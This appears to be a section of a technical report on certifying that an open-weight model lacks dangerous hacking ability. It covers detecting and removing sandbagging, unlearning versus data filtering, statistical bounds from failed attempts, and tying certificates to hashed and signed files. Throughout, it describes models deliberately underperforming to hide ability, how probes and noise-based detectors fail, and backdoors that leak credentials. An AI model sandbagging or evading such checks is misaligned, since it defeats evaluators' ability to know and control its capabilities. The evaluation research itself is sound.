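A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The blue team trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes' scores were high for Cedar on many tests, but they were also high whenever Baobab used a double negative, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal activity down into features that people can try to name, such as one for admitting a possible error.

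Taylor and colleagues divided the best accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where a model was holding back and 1.04 where it was not. Models that were only told to do badly often doubled their scores, which may explain why noise looked so promising earlier.

Training on a solved task from the same test was the most effective method. A single solution written by a Claude model raised Cedar above the score that its password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking test, so it missed Oak. When the researchers tried it later, Oak gained about 35 percentage points, although its password unlocked only 13, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much ability was hidden.

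Most models scored almost perfectly at tic-tac-toe after training on one game, but this result was an artefact. The opponent always played the same moves, so a model could replay the game it had trained on. A certifier should score a retrained model only on tasks that it cannot solve by copying its training examples.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. This helps a certifier, who does not need to prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab's gain of 10 points on GPQA Diamond helped convince the blue team, wrongly, that the model was sandbagging. But a user with one worked solution could get the same gain, so the certifier can use the highest score from any method that the claim allows.

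Oak's case matters more than Cedar's for a commercial model, because a developer that wants customers has reason to keep the model's general scores high and understate only the ability that the certificate covers. Training on other tasks failed to reveal this selective sandbagging. The certifier should therefore train Model M on practitioner-level hacking tasks, as the elicitation stage already does, rather than on general coding problems. Removing the model's refusals is not a substitute for this training either.

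The game had one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, which is too few for reliable error rates. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms strategically. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model could resist reinforcement learning, which would mislead testers about its abilities. Fine-tuning on worked solutions is therefore a useful second method.

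### Results on small models

Both models that hid ability in the game had 70 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest small models. Several studies from 2026 used smaller models.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, worked with Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which is just within the small range. The task was to find a security flaw in a piece of C or C++ code. They compared a password-locked version with the unmodified model on 51 flaws of kinds that a weaker model, Qwen3 8B, rarely finds:

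| Method | Locked model finds | Unmodified model finds |
|---|---|---|
| A simple request | 1% | 71% |
| Noise in the weights | 3% | 75% |
| Ten rounds of questions from Qwen3 8B | 39% | 76% |
| Short training on unrelated chat | 31% | 32% |
| Two training steps on Qwen3 8B's answers to similar tasks | 61% | 24% |

Adding noise recovered almost none of the hidden ability. Two steps of training on the same kind of task recovered most of it, even though Qwen3 8B's answers were mostly wrong. A certifier can therefore use this kind of training on tasks that its own staff cannot solve reliably.

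The right-hand column shows that training can damage the ability being tested. Training on unrelated chat brought the locked and unmodified models to about the same level, which suggests that the lock was gone, but that level was less than half the unmodified model's level before training. The certifier should therefore start with very little training, test after every few steps and keep the best result.

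Finke and colleagues also built a model that resisted these methods for longer, but further training eventually overcame its resistance too. Their testers could see only the models' final answers. For several models, the flaw appeared in the written reasoning but not in the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so a certifier should grade both the reasoning and the answer. This takes very little extra work, but it won't catch a model that holds back without writing out its reasons.

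Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, edited the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered multiple-choice science questions. For three ways of making a model hold back, changing one value at one layer worked in 28 of 33 runs, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. The same edit failed in all 15 runs on models made to hold back in a fourth way. A second method fully unlocked those models too, but it relied on a prompt that resembled the password.

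The method needs the weights and a run in which the model answers honestly, so that the tester knows what value to restore. A certifier facing a dishonest developer would not have such a run. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the edit could work without one.

Probes look less useful for small models than they did in the game. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, worked mostly with a 3-billion-parameter model. One probe separated their sandbagging model perfectly from the original, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from two harmless fine-tuned versions, because it had learned to recognise fine-tuning. Since developers fine-tune nearly every model they release, such a probe would flag almost all of them as sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*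 (2026) also reports that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly between types of deception. Soopal and colleagues add that a detector that catches one fixed case may still miss a developer who adapts to it.

Noise can cause false alarms on small models as well. *Neural Thickets* reports that random changes to the weights improved OLMo 3 7B, a base model whose training data and code are public. Nobody had trained it to sandbag, so a higher score after such changes does not show that a model was sandbagging.

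The least demanding methods need only the model's answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows one from neuropsychology, where doctors use it when they suspect a patient of faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing scores at about chance on a multiple-choice test. To score well below chance, a person has to recognise the right answers and avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses gets about 25 right on average and has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer.

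Small models told to do badly favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. That pattern is easy to check for, but a more sophisticated model could avoid it. Neither check applies to Model M's hacking tasks, where the model has to produce a working attack and guessing almost never succeeds.

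### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, but the evidence so far suggests that it mostly hides the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users can consistently undo existing unlearning methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where each step adjusts the weights once on a small batch of text. It cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a small change on top of an ability and leaves the ability itself in place.

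Leaving the knowledge out of the original training data lasts much longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data, and for the others they removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last stage to put harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

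They measured the result with WMDP, the question set that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. They found that choosing the longest answer every time gets 46% of its biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so some of the knowledge scores reported for small models may reflect test-taking tricks. To avoid this, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

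On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they had no visible loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best earlier safeguards did.

In the comparison most useful to a certifier, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Weapons-biology knowledge soon returned in the models whose developers had suppressed it with circuit breaking, a leading technique, but not in the filtered models. Since the Wikipedia training was not about weapons biology, the suppressed models must have already contained the knowledge. A certifier can run the same check on Model M. The check works better for facts than for general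 skills, because training on an unrelated task can also improve a harmless model's reasoning, as the auditing game showed.

Even so, 10,000 steps is not much training. The run took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $85 at the rental price assumed for Model M. A user with $1,000 could afford more than ten times as much training. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. This obstacle shrinks whenever somebody publishes a suitable collection.

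These filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats from a document in the prompt. On 1,000 questions, each answered in the summary of a scientific paper, they did well when given the summary, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the summary. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document could also read it without the model's help. This is a fair point when the task is to find a single fact, but less so when it is to combine many papers into a plan.

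These models were weak for their size, had no training as assistants and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. But much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which no developer of a useful coding model would leave out.

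For a claim about specialist knowledge, though, evidence of filtering gives a reason why the model should lack the ability, which failed tests do not. The certifier would need to see the training data, or at least a record of what the developer removed and how well the filter worked. O'Brien and colleagues found that frontier developers who mention filtering had not published such precise details.

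### What a clean result supports

In theory, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test would find. A certifier can therefore say only that a specified search found no hidden ability in Model M, not that Model M has none.

Finding no hidden ability is evidence of its absence only to the extent that the search could have found one. The certifier can test this by asking a separate team to hide a known ability in a copy of Model M, then checking whether its methods recover it. It should also run the methods on a copy with ordinary, harmless fine-tuning to see how often they raise false alarms. Both controls are practical on a small model. Recovering the ability shows only that the methods work against the kind of concealment the team used, and a developer may have used another.

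If the methods pass and Model M still scores low, the certifier could write:

We searched the 16-bit file of Model M for hidden ability. We trained it on worked solutions to practitioner-level cyber tasks and, separately, on unrelated text, and we graded its written reasoning as well as its answers. The same methods recovered an ability that another team had hidden in a copy of the model. No method raised the share of practice tasks solved above 2.9%. We found no evidence of hidden ability, but we cannot rule out ability hidden in a way that these methods would miss.

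The statement names one file because a compressed version may behave differently. The certifier also needs the weights to make the statement. If the developer only lets the certifier question the model through the developer's servers before release, the certifier cannot retrain the model or examine its internal activity. The remaining methods did worst in the auditing game. The certifier could then report the score, but should not say it had checked for hidden ability.

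## What a finite number of failed attempts proves

After three months of elicitation and a search for hidden ability, Model M still solves less than 3% of the practice tasks. The certifier then runs the final test on the secret tasks and must infer from the result how the model would do on tasks that nobody has tried. Even a model that fails every secret task may have a success rate above zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this point about rare events in 1983, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

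### From failures to an upper bound

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this run of failures would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

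Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After 100 failures, the bound is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 failures, lowering it to 1% takes 299, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

The 95% means that if certifiers used this method many times, the bound would be too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that Model M's success rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how likely a low rate seemed before the test. The bound never reaches zero, however many attempts fail. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that with a true success rate of 0.5%, 1,000 attempts would still all fail about 0.7% of the time.

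If the model solves some tasks, the certifier can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any number of successes. Its upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer successes in $n$ attempts would have had a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

With $k=0$, this is the same equation as before. (A two-sided interval usually allows 2.5% at each end, which makes the upper end slightly higher.)

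Model M's certificate requires an upper bound of 5% or less on the model's solve rate. The table gives the number of secret tasks, the most the model may solve and still pass, and its chance of passing if its true solve rate is 2.7%.

| Secret tasks | Most it may solve | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 20% |
| 93 | 1 | 28% |
| 208 | 5 | 51% |
| 500 | 16 | 80% |

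With 59 tasks, a true claim would fail the test four times out of five. The certifier would want about 500 tasks, and a panel of practitioners has to review each one first. Certifying a weaker model takes far fewer tasks. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would have a 92% chance of passing with 93 tasks.

The certifier also has to count every test the model takes. A model exactly at the 5% limit can pass a single test by luck up to one time in twenty. If its developer could keep asking for new tests and report only the best result, 14 tests could give the model a better than even chance of a certificate.

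### Forty attempts or eight tasks

A UK AI Security Institute test suite has 8 expert-level hacking tasks. Suppose a small model tries each one 5 times and never succeeds. If all 40 attempts count as independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 7%. If each task counts as only one independent trial, the bound is about 31%.

For those eight tasks, 7% is a valid upper limit on the model's average success rate per attempt, even if some tasks are harder than others. For any given average, 40 failures are most likely when all eight tasks have the same success rate, so the limit is conservative when the rates differ. But the model tried each task only five times, so its success rate on any single task could be as high as 45%.

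The 31% figure is the safe one to use for a claim about new expert tasks. It is an upper bound on the chance that the model would solve a new task at least once in five attempts. The certifier has seen only eight such tasks, and repeated attempts at them don't make that sample larger.

Repeated attempts at a problem often give the same result. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating every run as independent made the margin of error about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight.

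A correlation $\rho$ describes how alike the repeats are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. With $N$ tasks and $R$ attempts at each, the attempts are worth roughly this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.744, which makes the 40 attempts equivalent to about 10 independent ones and gives a bound of 26%. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, measured 0.48 in a pilot, which gives about 14 attempts and a bound of 20%. These figures are only rough guides, because when every attempt fails, the results can't show how closely the repeats agree, and the certifier would have to take $\rho$ from other models and tasks.

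Tasks can resemble each other too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the Clopper–Pearson interval assumes independent questions, and that several questions about one passage of text break this assumption. Ten hacking tasks built around the same program would also break it. If the certifier wrote Model M's 500 tasks around 50 programs, the tasks would provide less evidence than 500 independent ones.

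Model M's claim avoids the first difficulty because it is worded "at least once in ten attempts". All ten attempts at a task count as one result, so 500 tasks give 500 results, not 5,000. The certifier should spend any spare money on new tasks rather than on repeating old ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate that endless repetition would narrow the margin of error by only 14% for the median model on their problems. They ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary less than usual, so repetition might help more at more typical settings.

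### Many attempts at one task

An attacker may care about only one target and be able to try it over and over. Suppose a model fails 300 times at one particular task, which gives an upper bound of 1% per attempt. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 failures can't show that. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One success is enough if the attacker can check each result, for instance by seeing whether a login works.

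To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt has to be below about 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,400 failures on the same task. In general, the tester needs about 58 times as many failures as the attacker has attempts, because

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

At the earlier estimate of $5 for a long attempt with Model M, 58,400 attempts would cost about $292,000 for a single task.

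These figures apply to one task. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that across a family of tasks, repeated attempts achieve less than the average success rate suggests. Suppose a model has a 2% success rate on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, so the average is 1%. After 1,000 attempts at each task, it will have solved almost exactly half of them, whereas applying the simple formula to the average predicts nearly all. This limit offers little protection if attackers can choose their targets, since they will find out which half is possible.

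The number of users also matters when each tries only a few times. Model M's claim limits one user's chance of success on a random task. If 10,000 people each tried a different random task ten times, the claim would still allow up to about 500 of them to succeed.

### How much small models gain from repetition

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If a tester has recorded $N$ attempts at a task and $C$ of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

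$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $N$ all failed. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested several small models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. Some of that 57% may be lucky guesses, because only the final answer had to be right. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included less code.

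Newer models show the same pattern. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave two 9-billion-parameter models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks meant to be manageable for small models, Tmax-9B's score rose from 55.1% with one attempt to 84.0% with 32. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on command-line tasks, scored 72.8% with one attempt.

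The results for the other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, show how much depends on being able to check the answers:

| What the user does | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Makes 32 and lets Qwen3.5-9B choose one | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Makes 32 and lets GLM-5.2 choose one | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Makes 32 and can check them all | 85.0% | 56.2% |

On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts. A tester who made only five of those attempts would have had an 84% chance of seeing no success. Small models are also bad at judging their own work, and Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes.

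A certificate should therefore state both the number of attempts and whether the user can check the results. For hacking tasks, the certifier should assume that users can check the results. For tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a secret operation, the second row of the table is closer to what a user of the small model alone would get.

The formula for pass@k can't estimate success rates for more attempts than the tester made. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts them from a limited number of samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test question produces the behaviour to extrapolate to far more questions than anyone could test. Both methods assume that the pattern in the test continues, and if the model has never succeeded, the tester has no success curve to extend.

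If the weights are open, a certifier can calculate the exact probability that the model would write a known solution, even if that probability is one in a billion. This helps a little, but it gives only a lower bound on the model's success rate, because most hacking tasks have many solutions.

### What no number of tests can settle

These bounds all concern averages, such as the share of a family of tasks that a model solves. A worst-case claim, such as "there is no input for which this model writes a working attack", is stronger. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, proves that tests can support claims about averages but generally cannot support worst-case claims.

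For averages, the tester must know the distribution of tasks and be able to draw from it at random. The number of tests then depends on the precision required, whatever kind of model it is. A certifier might want separate averages for $m$ distributions, such as web servers, phone apps and office networks. If these have nothing in common, the number of tests grows in proportion to $m$. If they overlap, one test can count towards several of them, and the number needed is of the order

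$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and $V$ is smaller the more the distributions overlap.

For the worst case, Wu and colleagues consider a model that reads $n$ bits and answers 0 or 1, where 1 means a mistake. The tester can choose each question in the light of earlier answers, and wants to know how many of the $2^n$ possible inputs lead to mistakes, give or take $M$. For long enough inputs, no method that asks at most $T$ questions can do this with a success rate of two thirds for every model if

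$$T(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}$$

There are too few questions if their number, multiplied by slightly more than twice the permitted error, is at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs. With 100-bit inputs and a permitted error of one million, even $10^{23}$ questions would be too few.

The proof uses a coin toss to choose between two models. One always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on a randomly placed block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs and 0 everywhere else. The tester has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block. If it misses, it sees only zeros from either model, and any estimate it gives will be off by more than $M$ for at least one of them. The tester is therefore wrong at least three eighths of the time. Recognising the block takes only two comparisons, so even very small models can behave this way.

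This theorem is about certifying competence, because the hidden block contains mistakes. Wu and colleagues don't discuss certifying incompetence, but their proof can be adapted by letting 1 stand for a success. One model then fails on every input, the other succeeds on a hidden block of inputs, and the tester still can't tell them apart.

Applying the theorem to real models takes more care, because a model needs no skill to make a mistake, but to produce a working attack it needs either a stored solution or the ability to find one. At the earlier estimate of 6.8 gigabytes of knowledge, Model M could store millions of one-kilobyte solutions. A model could also have a general skill but use it only when the prompt contains a trigger, as the password-locked models do. In either case, the theorem is a serious problem for a certifier. If a model has neither the solutions nor the skill, it has no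 hidden capability, but a tester who sees only its answers can't rule out either one.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many examples are needed to prove that a model computes exactly the intended function. For some functions a modest number is enough. But if the model might contain one extra gate (a basic unit of a circuit), or one extra attention head in a simplified transformer, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the input. That one extra part is enough to recognise a single pattern in the input and change the answer. The number of examples grows so fast because there are exponentially many possible patterns and each example rules out only one.

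Allowing a few exceptions hardly makes the certificate easier to establish. A manageable number of examples can be enough if the certificate allows a fixed share of wrong answers, but there are so many possible inputs that even a small share allows an enormous number of errors.

Similar errors arise without anyone planting them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 small transformers to recognise correct sums of 10-bit numbers. Ten of them passed extensive checks but still made mistakes on new sums, typically about five each, and no two made the same mistake. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all ten models, but random testing would have needed about three million for a 95% chance of doing so.

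The theorem assumes that the tester can only ask questions, but a certifier with the weights can also retrain the model and examine its internal activity. Nobody has proved that those methods always find a hidden ability, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem also covers every possible model of a given kind, and testing can be easier for a more restricted kind. In an example from Wu and colleagues, any wrong function is wrong on half of all inputs, so a few random tests expose it. Tests of easy tasks would be similarly informative if small models that fail at them nearly always fail at harder tasks too, but that is an assumption about how training works, and the certifier needs evidence for it.

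### The two parts of Model M's claim

The claim about Model M is partly about an average over randomly chosen tasks, which results on 500 secret tasks can support. But it also covers any user within certain limits, which makes it a worst-case claim about prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The 95% confidence doesn't extend to that part, because the 500 results don't apply to a user who knows a better method than the certifier found.

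Evidence for the second part has to come from the search for better methods, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's lab, gives a way to calculate this. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a search finds something in a model that has the ability, and $q_0$ the chance that it appears to find something in a model that doesn't. A search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by

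$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, one such search cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If $q_0$ is 85%, the odds fall only to two thirds of that value. Kaur's figures are illustrations, but a certifier could estimate both rates by making more control copies of Model M, some with a planted ability and some with harmless fine-tuning. It would need dozens, because one or two would leave the rates very uncertain.

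Repeating the same search adds little if it would miss the same things each time. Kaur concludes that failed attempts, however many, are almost no evidence that a model lacks an ability under every possible method.

### Formal certificates

Proving the limit from the weights, without sampling, would be better. Engineers do this for some small neural networks, but Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that such methods don't scale to language models and lose too much precision. They instead offer a programming language for statistical certificates. The certifier writes a program that generates random test prompts, runs the model on them and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. In one example, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a set of adversarial prompts. Because the program defines the distribution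 of prompts, other people can draw new prompts from it and check the result. The certificate doesn't cover prompts that the program would never generate.

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation*, predict a model's scores on tasks it hasn't tried. They compared 157 models on 86 tasks and found that about eight underlying factors describe most of the pattern in the scores. A model's results on a few well-chosen tasks give a range for its score on another, and their 95% ranges contained the actual score close to 95% of the time. This could help a certifier decide which tasks to test first. The method is weaker as an upper bound, because it assumes that the new task draws on the same factors as the old ones, and it predicts an ordinary benchmark score, not what a determined user could achieve.

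Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do prove a bound that holds for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a second, much smaller model called a guide, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. The main model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The system returns it only if the main model's probability of writing it, $L(y|x)$, is not too far above the guide's probability, $G(y)$:

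$$L(y|x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$$

Here $N$ is the length of the response and $k$ sets how strict the filter is. If a response fails the filter, the system tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer. The probability that the system returns a particular response $y$ is therefore at most $2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$. The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise this limit.

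Emde and colleagues tried this on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. The bound was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic responses they checked. The filter also rejected some good answers. The system scored 73.4% on a medical test without the filter, 66.7% when every off-topic response in their test set had to have a probability below $10^{-5}$, and 47.7% when the limit was $10^{-10}$.

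The bound applies to each exact response separately, but there may be billions of ways to word the same harmful instructions, and their probabilities add up. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total for all forbidden responses. The guide can also miss a bad answer that would be fine in another context, such as "once a year" in response to a question about showering rather than tax reports.

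A more basic weakness for an open-weight model is that the certificate covers the main model, the guide and the filter together, while anyone who downloads the files can run the main model alone. Emde and colleagues know of no useful bound for a general model without the filter. They can certify only that the probability of any response is at most 1, which is true of any probability. A user can therefore remove the proven limit of one in ten billion by deleting a few lines of code. The certificate is much more useful when a company runs the whole system on its own servers, because the company can keep the filter in place.

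The guide on its own is harder to misuse than the full system. Emde and colleagues expect a model trained only on permitted text to be very unlikely to give useful answers on other subjects, and nobody can remove that protection by deleting code. But the guide would be much worse at its permitted job, and a user could still fine-tune it on other subjects.

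## Tying the certificate to the files people run

Suppose Model M solves 12 of the 500 secret tasks, few enough to pass. The certifier ran that test on the developer's 16-bit file, with one program, one prompt format and one limit on reasoning. Most users will run something else, such as a 4-bit version made by a stranger, a retrained copy, or a merged model, which combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The test result helps these users only if they know how their file relates to the one the certifier tested.

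*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the guidance advises them to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it received the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does, because, in the guidance's words, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

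Ordinary tests could easily miss a backdoor like those planted in two recent attacks, but comparing the altered file with the original would immediately reveal the change. In one attack, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered model leaked a project's credentials when it ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

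### Hash, signature and test record

The certifier first computes a hash of every file it tested. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A user whose copy has the hash listed on the certificate therefore has the tested file. The certifier should hash the configuration, the prompt template and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads, as well as the weights, because all of them affect the results.

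A hash that doesn't match is less informative, because someone may have retrained the model or may only have saved the same weights in another format. A matching hash also doesn't show who wrote the list of hashes, so an attacker who replaces both the model and the list can fool a user who checks one against the other.

A signature deals with that attack. The developer uses its private key to compute a signature for the model, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the signer was honest or that nobody had stolen the key.

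The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, distinguishes integrity claims, which link a model's hash to whoever vouches for it, from provenance claims, which describe the process that produced the model. Model M's certificate needs both. If the developer signs the 4-bit file, users know who published it, but not that it came from the 16-bit file the certifier tested. The developer should therefore also sign a statement giving the source file's hash, the quantisation software and its settings. Once the weights are public, anyone can check this statement by repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes, provided the software always produces the same output from the same input.

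The certifier then records how it ran the model, because identical files with the same hash can still run differently. For example, NVIDIA stores many of the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large model with 550 billion parameters, in 4 bits. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the calculations also use 4-bit activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes. The older Hopper chips can't calculate in that format, so the software uses 16-bit activations instead, which changes the arithmetic.

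Phones vary more. Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who works on phone models, explains that a single iPhone may run parts of a model on three kinds of processor. The phone also generates some of the code for running the model, so the certifier could not have hashed that code. Engineers often quantise activations, remove parts of the model or replace its operations with mathematically equivalent ones, which can still give slightly different results because of rounding.

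The record for Model M should therefore list the hardware, the software versions, the precision of weights and activations, the reasoning setting, the token limit and the agent software. Other people can then repeat the test, though they can still run the model differently. For an upper-bound claim, the recorded settings need to be those that produced the best performance the certifier found during elicitation.

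### Bonsai 27B

In July 2026, the company PrismML released two compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) lists the original at about 54 gigabytes in 16-bit form and a good 4-bit version at 18 gigabytes, which is still too large for a phone. A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory lets an app use only about 6.

The smaller Bonsai file is 3.9 gigabytes, about a fourteenth the size of the original. Each weight is either −1 or +1, and each group of weights shares a 16-bit multiplier, which brings the average to 1.125 bits per weight. The larger "ternary" version also allows weights of zero, which brings its average to 1.71 bits per weight and its size to 5.9 gigabytes.

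PrismML tested all three versions on 15 benchmarks with reasoning switched on:

| Type of benchmark | Original (54 GB) | Ternary (5.9 GB) | 1-bit (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool use and agentic tasks | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
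| Average of all 15 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The 1-bit version keeps 90% of the original's average score, but its mathematics score falls by less than 4 points while its tool-use score falls by 14. PrismML writes that tool use "stays within a few points" of the original, which is generous for the ternary version's 6-point drop and wrong for the 1-bit version. A hacking agent depends on tools, so a certifier who looked only at the average would miss the loss that matters most for a claim like the one made for Model M.

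These are the developer's own figures for general benchmarks, and none of them measures hacking. They also can't be generalized to other compressed files, because the number of bits per weight is a poor guide to how much ability a file has kept. PrismML reports that the most aggressive conventional compression of the same model scores significantly lower than the 1-bit Bonsai while taking up 2.5 times as much memory. NVIDIA reports that it shrank Nemotron 3 Ultra from 1,121 to 352 gigabytes with almost no loss, partly by keeping the more sensitive layers at higher precision.

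### Which results carry over

A certified upper bound on Qwen3.6 27B's capability would probably also hold for Bonsai, since both Bonsai versions scored lower than the original in every category. The bound would overstate their capability, which is safer than understating it.

A result for the compressed file doesn't apply to the original. If a certifier tested only the 1-bit version on tool use and applied its score of 66 to the whole family, it would understate the score of the original 54-gigabyte file by 14 points. A developer that wants a low score therefore has a reason to submit its most compressed file, so the certifier should require the most precise one.

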